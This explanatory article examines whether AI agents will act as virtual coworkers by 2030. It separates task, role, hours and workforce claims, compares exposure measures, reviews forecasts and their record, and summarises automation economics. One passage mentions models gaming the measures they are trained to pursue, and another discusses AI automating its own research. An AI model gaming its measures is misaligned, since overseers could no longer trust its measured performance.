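# Whether AI agents will work as virtual coworkers by 2030, and what evidence would show it

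## What "virtual coworker" means

A virtual coworker is a software agent, built on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, that holds a continuing role in an organization, takes requests from several people there and finishes work without step-by-step direction. The debate about virtual coworkers concerns knowledge work, meaning paid work, such as accounting, programming or administration, that people do mostly at a computer and whose inputs and outputs are mainly information. Some AI developers and forecasters expect organizations to delegate much of this work to agents by 2030, roughly as they would to a remote colleague. Others expect slower or narrower change. They disagree partly because people use "virtual coworker" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

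### From chatbot to agent

For example, a finance analyst at a mid-sized company prepares a monthly budget report comparing what each department spent in October with what it had planned to spend. The analyst has to ask a colleague in sales for the revised revenue forecast and a colleague in facilities which repair bills are still to come, because neither is in the accounting system. The finance manager has to approve the report before it goes to the directors.

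With a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages using a language model, the analyst can paste in a table and ask why travel spending rose. The reply may contain a good explanation and a usable paragraph, but the analyst still has to export the data, write to sales and facilities, chase whoever does not answer and take the draft to the manager. With an AI agent, the analyst asks for the October report, and the agent opens the accounting system, builds the comparison, writes to the two colleagues and reminds one of them a day later. It finds that the facilities figure covers September, asks again, drafts the text and submits it for approval. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes conversational models, which mainly supply information and leave the work to the user, from agents, which act on the user's behalf.

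The word "agent" is older than language models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In an office, the environment is files, mailboxes and web pages, and the agent reaches them through tools, software that lets it fetch a page or click a button. Engineers use the word "scaffold" for the software that surrounds the language model and supplies its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts.

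*How are AI agents used?* (2026) identifies three properties that determine what an agent can do with a goal. Autonomy is the ability to work without outside direction, and it depends on how people configure the system. Goal complexity is the ability to break a broad objective into steps and adapt the plan over a long period, which depends on the model and its memory. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools. The budget report requires all three, because even a very capable model cannot get the sales forecast without access to email, and an agent with full access will still fail if it forgets by Thursday what it asked on Monday.

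A person who hands over the whole report and judges only the result is delegating to the agent rather than working alongside it. Mittal and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, and they point out that it involves a good deal of discretion. The instruction "prepare the October report", for example, leaves open whom to ask, how often to remind them and what to do about a late bill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a stricter standard, under which delegation also assigns responsibility, so that someone is accountable for the outcome. It lists features of a task that affect how safely a person can hand it over, including verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). The budget report is only partly verifiable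 and only partly reversible. Anyone can check the sums, but hardly anyone can quickly check the judgment that an overspend is temporary, and the analyst can withdraw a draft but not a report that the directors have already read.

Much of what people call delegation meets neither standard. Mittal and colleagues open with a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times longer than doing the work alone. Someone who supervises an agent this closely has delegated very little.

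### Where the phrase came from

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the coming decade of AI. He argued that developers were leaving easy gains unused, and that using them would lead from chatbots to agents that look like "drop-in remote worker replacements". "Drop-in" makes this a strong claim, because it suggests that an employer could put the software into an existing job and change little around it. In the same passage he imagines models that work "beside us as coworkers", so the idea of replacing workers was mixed with the idea of working alongside them from the start. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley and warned that it relied on a lot of speculation.

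In July 2024 Lattice, which sells human-resources software, took the idea literally and announced that it would give AI workers official employee records, with onboarding, training and goals (Every, *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart*). Critics, including executives at other AI companies, objected at once. Three days later Lattice said it would "not further pursue digital workers in the product", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog.

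In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, as HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reported. A month later, his essay *Three Observations* introduced the wording that caught on, predicting that agents "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers". His example was a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and be surprisingly bad at some things. One such agent would be much less capable than Aschenbrenner's replacement worker, but Altman's prediction was ambitious in scale. He asked readers to imagine a million of these agents, and then the same in every field of knowledge work.

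Sellers were less careful. *Meet your new AI workplace companion*, Nicoud's article for IBM, describes how the startup Artisan advertised its "virtual employees" with the slogan "Stop hiring humans", and how Humatron's founder promised customers little day-to-day difference between its AI workers and human colleagues. An IBM executive quoted in the article says agents are there to augment people rather than replace them.

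By 2026 some products had features that fit the word "coworker" better. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's model Claude that joins the messaging program Slack as a team member. One Claude serves everybody in a channel, remembers what people have discussed there, can follow up unprompted on requests that have gone quiet, and can work on a project for hours or days. Administrators decide which tools and data it can reach. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts it with Slackbot, a private assistant to a single user. Yet Slack's advertising quotes a customer who calls Slackbot "my brilliant colleague", so a product's label is a poor guide to the role it fills.

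How the work gets done is a better guide. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Shenoy ranked products by who starts the work, how long it runs and how much supervision remains. Copilots that answer questions rank lowest, followed by agents that work for a few minutes while the user stays involved, then agents that run in the background or for weeks. The "AI coworker" ranks highest because it acts on its own initiative.

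### Four claims under one name

A task is one unit of work with an output. A job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for how they fit together, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as budget analyst. These terms help distinguish the different things people mean when they predict virtual coworkers by the end of 2030.

- The task claim is that agents finish delegated tasks. It is true if, across the main kinds of computer work, people can give an agent a whole task with the inputs and permissions it needs, and can accept the result about as often as they would accept a competent professional's. Checking must also cost less than doing the task.
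- The role claim is that agents hold a continuing role among colleagues. For this to be true, ordinary organizations, and not only AI developers, would have to keep agents in standing roles for months at a time, with several people sending them requests and nobody directing the steps. The agent in finance would have produced every budget report since the spring and would know that facilities always answers late.
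- The hours claim is that agents replace most of the hours in an occupation. The figure to watch is the automated share of hours: the share of the hours people would otherwise have worked that agents replace, after subtracting the time people spend instructing the agents, checking their work and repairing it. The claim is true of an occupation once that share passes one half, and it can be true of translators and false of lawyers.
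- The workforce claim is that agents replace most knowledge workers. It requires that more than half of the people who would otherwise have held knowledge-work jobs no longer hold them, because agents do the work. Jobs lost to a recession or to moving offices abroad do not count.

If one claim is true, the next may still be false. An agent may handle every task that comes with all its inputs and still be a poor colleague, because in an organization other people often hold the inputs and the right to decide. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls this organizational difficulty, to distinguish it from the technical difficulty of the task itself. The hours claim could also be true without the role claim. An occupation made up of self-contained pieces, such as translating product descriptions, could lose most of its hours to agents that start afresh each time and never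 deal with a colleague. Losing most hours does not necessarily mean losing most workers either, because a company may ask for twice as many budget reports if each takes half as long.

Altman's supervised junior engineer fits the task claim and a little of the role claim, whereas a drop-in replacement for remote workers suggests at least the hours claim. The stronger claims have much larger economic stakes. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that fully automating remote work would double the size of the economy in its most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in an optimistic scenario that its author thinks is more likely. Full automation goes further than even the workforce claim.

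### Exposure, augmentation, automation and displacement

Researchers rarely observe directly whether any of the four claims is true. Many begin with exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, provides the usual definition. It sorts tasks by whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A task has direct exposure (E1) if the model alone could do this, and falls in a second class (E2) if additional software built on top of the model would be needed. Other tasks are unexposed (E0).

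Researchers calculate an occupation's exposure by converting the classes of its tasks into numbers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) scores an E1 task 1, an E2 task δ and an E0 task 0, then averages the scores, weighting each by the share of working time the task takes. δ is usually set to one half. Mouchel and colleagues found that most of the difference between their 2026 ratings and the 2023 ratings comes from tasks that depend on software not yet built, and that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve.

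The best-known result of the 2023 work is that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object to the use of these numbers in policy debates as predictions of who will lose work. They cite a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer AI models applied the same rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Eloundou and colleagues had warned that their own analysis would largely fail if a list of tasks misrepresented how people do their jobs. Exposure is therefore most relevant to the task claim, and even there it is a judgment about what AI could do rather than a record of work it has finished.

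The remaining terms describe what happens once people use the technology. Augmentation means that a person does the work with AI's help, and automation means that the AI does it instead. Displacement means that people lose paid work, or fail to get it, because AI does that work. These definitions are hard to apply cleanly to an actual month of work in the finance department.

Suppose the October report used to take the analyst ten hours: two to get the figures from sales and facilities, six to reconcile the accounts and write the draft, and two to see the report through approval. The company now has an agent but has not connected it to email, so the analyst still collects the two figures and gets the manager's approval. The agent reconciles the accounts and writes the draft. The analyst spends half an hour instructing it and an hour and a half checking and fixing its work. That cuts the six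 hours to two, so the report now takes the analyst six hours instead of ten.

Suppose also that raters class drafting as E1, collecting the figures as E2 and approval as E0. Exposure is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.2 × 0, or 70%. The other measures give quite different results.

| Measure | What it counts | The October report |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, with δ at one half | Working time in tasks that AI could speed up enough | 70% |
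| Exposure, with δ at zero | The same, with no credit for software still to be built | 60% |
| Usage record | Whether the user handed the work over or worked alongside the AI | Automation |
| Automated share of hours, for the report | Hours replaced, net of instructing, checking and repairing | 40% |
| Automated share of hours, for a job of 160 hours a month | The same four hours, set against everything the analyst does | 2.5% |
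| Displacement | People who lose or fail to get paid work | None |

The size of the task being rated matters as much as the choice of measure. If the raters had treated "prepare the monthly budget report" as a single task, the reduction from ten hours to six would have saved only 40% of the time, short of the 50% threshold, and the report would not have counted as directly exposed.

Anthropic's measure relies on usage records. As Mouchel and colleagues describe it, a task gets a positive score only if the company's data contain at least 100 uses of Claude for it and it had already been rated feasible in the 2023 ratings. The score is then multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that gives automated use more weight than augmented use. A request for a complete draft would raise the score, but the measure would not count the hour and a half that the analyst spent correcting the draft in a spreadsheet.

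Some economists would also dispute the word "automation" in the table. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the use of AI as augmentation as long as experienced people steer the machine's work and vouch for it, and as substitution once they stop checking the work or automate the checking. By this standard, the October report is augmentation, even though the agent wrote every line of the draft. It would become substitution if the analyst stopped reading the drafts.

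An agent can also displace a worker without any single report being identifiable as the cause. If the company produces forty such reports a month, the agent saves 160 hours, which is one full-time job. The company may dismiss an analyst, or it may wait until one leaves and not advertise the vacancy. In the second case nobody is laid off, and the person displaced is a potential applicant who never hears of the job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reproduces both routes in a simulated labor market. Most displacement came from layoffs when AI workers were much cheaper than people. As the price of AI workers approached that of human labor, layoffs stopped and all the displacement came through reduced hiring. A simulation can show that displacement through reduced hiring is possible, but not how common it will be.

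Companies that sell these agents have a reason to prefer the word "augmentation" to "automation". The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won’t stop snitching to your boss* (2026) describes Junior, an agent whose maker insists that it augments workers rather than replacing them, because they can move to higher-level work. Inside that company, Junior was increasingly taking over customer-support triage, basic analysis and coordination from junior staff. That is automation of those tasks, and it becomes displacement if the company then hires fewer junior staff.

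## Forecasts for 2030 and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will do office work as well as people. One group sees roughly even odds before 2028, while the typical answer in a large expert survey is 2050. Few forecasters use the phrase "virtual coworker", and they are often predicting different events, so comparing the years alone is misleading.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs that survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It sends monthly questions to more than 300 experts in industry, academia and policy, to members of the American public and to "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from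 April and May 2026. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and four other groups about growth and employment.

The earliest dates come from people who follow AI research closely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Also in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he had brought his own date forward in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects a longer wait.

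| Source | Event or quantity | Forecast | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Share of US work hours in 2030 in which generative AI assists | Median expert 18%, median member of the public 10% | Task, indirectly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Task |
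| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | "Moderate" or "rapid" progress in AI capabilities by 2030 | Average economist 61.4% | Task |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | Share of adults in the US labor force in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55%, down from 62% | Workforce |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development | Task |
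| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Task |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Task |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Hours and workforce |

Most rows are about what AI will be able to do, and only a few of the numbers are about hours or jobs. Nobody asked these forecasters whether agents will hold continuing roles, which the role claim requires.

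### Assisted hours and lost jobs

The 18% figure is the experts' forecast of what a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study, would estimate, according to the question as reproduced on Manifold's prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Their median forecast for 2027 was 8%. For 2030, the median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that the share would fall below 9%.

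The survey's organizers showed the experts a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The 18% forecast is nine times the figure the experts saw and just over four times the revised one, so any expert who multiplied the starting figure to get a forecast might have answered higher if shown 4.1%. Prices on Manifold imply a median of about 24%, but the market is tiny and its traders bet play money.

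More importantly, the share of assisted hours includes only hours that people still work. For the October budget report, the analyst spends two of the six remaining hours instructing the agent and checking its draft. The statistic includes that third as assisted time but excludes the four hours that the agent replaced. If the agent took over the whole report, the assisted hours would drop to zero. A low share in 2030 could therefore mean that few people use AI, or that agents work on their own.

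The panel's forecast for jobs bears more directly on the workforce claim. In the first surveys, the median expert expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the trend continued. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would have removed about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs that would otherwise have existed, and the workforce claim requires more than half. The panel was more pessimistic about beginners. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain at about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and again in 2023. Some respondents blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy.

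Economists expect little visible change by 2030. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the median economist expects the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. Much of that decline would happen anyway as the population ages. The median forecast for economic growth is 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run projections.

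The consulting firm McKinsey published a much higher number in 2023. In the midpoint of its adoption scenarios, activities that fill about 30% of the hours Americans work could be automated by 2030. McKinsey attached no probability to this scenario, which includes physical work and older kinds of software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Karger and colleagues contrast his warning with the economists' milder expectations.

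### Different milestones

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the choice of milestone. For the 2050 date, LEAP's organizers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A shortfall in a single occupation could therefore delay the date long after agents had mastered bookkeeping and translation. The task claim requires agents only to match a competent professional, so an expert who answers 2050 for AGI may expect the task claim to come true much sooner.

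In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. This suggests that many of the experts think AI could handle a day's programming fairly reliably two decades before it outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation.

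The AGI date is also conditional. Experts first estimated the probability that most panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Assuming this happens, their median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Somebody who held all of these median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. So 2050 is too early as the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. A footnote to the institute's announcement also describes the milestone as beating top human performance, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

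The AI Futures Project's forecast is much earlier than the panel's, even though its milestone is at least as demanding. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The gap therefore comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions.

### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The earliest forecasts assume that AI will first automate AI research, and that the resulting burst of progress will produce systems that can do everything else. They do not simply extend the present rate of improvement in office agents.

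Erdil describes the mechanism in the Patel interview as a "software-only singularity". A company has a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI models find more efficient ways to use both, which yields still better models that find further improvements. If each round of gains is large enough to drive the next, ten years of progress might fit into six months. If the gains shrink from round to round, the process dies out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident in a long-running loop, and gives it perhaps a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects current models' weaknesses, such as their need for large amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" afterward.

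Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier mainly because of one new report. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. From this, the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. These methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

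The methods are only partly independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own work. One extrapolates from staff reports of their own productivity, which the group says may be too optimistic. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, but doubted that any would overturn its conclusion. Every date is based on the assumption that neither companies nor governments will deliberately slow development.

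Patel arrived at a similar view through mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind after AI, which had been failing at school competitions in 2024, took 88 hours in the fall of 2026 to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Patel argues that AI research suits it even better. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, which proving many conjectures does not necessarily help them do, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and it can measure this. AI's persistence and broad memory for other people's ideas should therefore help a lot in AI research.

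Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them. Patel responds to her comment in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), arguing that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements found on narrow problems tend to spread, citing the transformer, the design behind current language models, which researchers invented to improve machine translation. His answer is fair for general learning ability but weaker for the organizational side of office work, such as knowing which colleague to ask or when to bother the manager, because nobody has an equally clear measure of it.

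Patel calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, remarking that it can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His forecast is hard to test in offices because, if he is right, agents could perform poorly as coworkers until shortly before they become excellent. Slow uptake in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against his forecast. The pace of AI research would be a better early test.

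Medians also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. If a forecaster thinks that either the feedback loop will take off soon or progress will take decades, raising the probability of a takeoff from 45% to 55% can make the median ten years earlier. Patel notes that the two men agreed on more than he had expected, including that the chance is high enough that a plan is needed.

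### From capability to use

Even people who agree on what AI will be able to do may disagree about what happens next. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two questions by describing three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student.
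- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and most people at most other cognitive and physical tasks.

A capability counts only if an AI system can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Adoption is a separate matter, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or difficult integration could delay it.

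The rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every paralegal and clerk in 2030, would nearly make the task claim true, but the economists' forecasts for that scenario fall far short of the workforce claim. They expect the economy to grow by about 3.5% a year and labor force participation (the share of American adults working or looking for work) to drop to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Their reasons for expecting gradual change include slow adoption, possible infrastructure shortages, policy responses and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies.

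The researchers also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they held different views about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they expected different rates of technical progress. This contradicts the common belief that people who expect little economic change simply underestimate the technology. The finding does not settle the dispute with the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to surpass top experts at virtually everything, perhaps before 2028. The survey's fastest scenario for 2030 assumes less capable AI than that.

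### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

LEAP had used a similar set of scenarios in its first survey, and its report of the answers led to a dispute about wording. The original report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the organizers had only asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

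*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why the two questions have different answers. Titotal credits another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then expect "rapid" to get 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the votes. An expert with the same views about the panel who predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

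Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The published 23% is probably a mixture of beliefs about AI and predictions about a vote.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design because anyone can count the votes, and so reward accurate forecasters, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that each of its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the report as a whole. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and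 adding a separate question that can be scored. Karger and colleagues asked respondents directly for their probabilities, so their figure of 61.4% for moderate or rapid progress does not have this flaw.

The correction did not address another of Bouchard's criticisms, that respondents had no option below the slow scenario. Even that scenario includes a good deal of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow", and the description may have nudged others toward expecting more. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, and that some respondents believed the slow scenario had already arrived. If informed people disagree about whether a scenario has already happened, its probability is a poor guide to when agents will be able to do a particular job.

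### How earlier forecasts fared

Sam Altman's prediction that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 is difficult to score because "might" allows for failure and "join" is vague. Some workers, especially programmers, used agents that year. But if Altman meant that agents would become colleagues, figures from Anthropic suggest he was wrong. Patel reports that the company estimated Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. If agents led almost none of the work at a leading AI developer just after 2025 ended, they had probably not become colleagues in ordinary companies. Altman was too early, though the increase by August suggests he was not early by much for some of the work at AI companies.

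Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, thinks she erred in the other direction. In January 2026 she predicted the time horizon that the best model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes about half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours. Five weeks later METR measured a new model at around 14 hours, later corrected to 12. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

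She traced the error to a rule of thumb. Over the long run the time horizon had doubled about every seven months, so she had assumed two doublings a year, plus a little for recent acceleration. But during 2025 alone it had doubled every three and a half months, and extending that pace from five hours gives 54 hours by the end of 2026. Still, the February measurement had not exceeded her median, and it was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Her revised guess was bolder than the original forecast and harder to check, since she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. She also kept her estimate of a 10% chance that companies would fully automate AI research during 2026. By November even the AI Futures Project was placing that in 2027, consistent with the 90% chance she had implied that it would not happen in 2026.

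Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the fifteen problems, two more than earlier models had solved between them, so the improvement was smaller than it looks in percentages. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

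AI progress again ran ahead of expert forecasts in the spring of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. AI also solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem about a year after experts were asked in 2025 how likely this was by 2040. The median expert had given it a 60% chance, and a quarter of the experts had put it below 30%.

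The panelists have adjusted only modestly. Over nine months, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel's record is a reason to suspect that its dates for the task claim are too late. It is much weaker evidence about the hours and workforce claims, because a higher test score does not show how quickly a finance department will change its procedures.

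The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* was a detailed story in which AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the part set in 2025 with what happened, and found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They were grading their own work, but the result was unflattering. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

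The group's later forecasts then underestimated the pace of progress. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work, had slipped to late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029, and by November he and his coauthors thought it likely in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report. Dates that shift this much within a year reflect the latest evidence more than settled knowledge of the trend, and another surprise could make them later again.

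Forecasts about use have had less time to succeed or fail. The panel's median forecast of 8% for assisted work hours can be checked in 2027, as can Erdil's predictions that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year.

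## Economic theory on tasks, jobs and delegation

Economists who study automation usually analyze tasks rather than whole occupations. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced this approach in 2003 to explain the effects of computers (*The Agentic Economy*, 2026). They separated routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, from non-routine ones. Computers replaced people at routine tasks such as posting entries to a ledger, but made them more productive at non-routine ones such as advising a client. The same computer could therefore take over some of an accountant's work and make the accountant more valuable. The unit of analysis also affects estimates of automation risk. Researchers who rated individual tasks often found a lower risk than Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had found for whole occupations.

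Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the idea into a model of the economy in which firms assign each task to people or machines. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists the three effects that a new technology has on labor in this model. Displacement is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect counteracts displacement, because cheaper production raises output and so demand for the tasks people still do. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people, such as supervising agents. The net effect can be bad for workers even when the technology is unimpressive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes "so-so automation", in which a machine is only marginally better than the worker it replaces, so it displaces workers with hardly any productivity gain to offset the loss.

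Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because machines improve faster than people. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to match a worker's, so the switch itself brings no gain. A company that replaces an analyst's drafting with an equally expensive agent is no better off in the first month, but it may be much better off three years later.

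### From savings on tasks to productivity

According to Hulten's theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces) rises by roughly those tasks' share of all costs multiplied by the average saving on them. For example, if tasks that account for 5% of costs become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 1%.

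Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to the coming decade. He took about 20% of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that automating would be worth the expense for about 23% of those. Experiments suggested a saving of about 27% in labor costs, and labor makes up about 55% of total costs. Multiplying the four (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55) gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

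Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the answer. *AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate and a larger one by Anthropic into the same formula and traces the whole gap to the saving per task, which Acemoglu took from controlled experiments and Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude. Those conversations omit the time users spend checking, so Anthropic's figure may well be too high. The 23% share of exposed tasks worth automating is also questionable, because it comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. If every exposed task were worth automating and the saving were 80%, the formula would give a gain of almost 9% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who disputed several of Acemoglu's choices, calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

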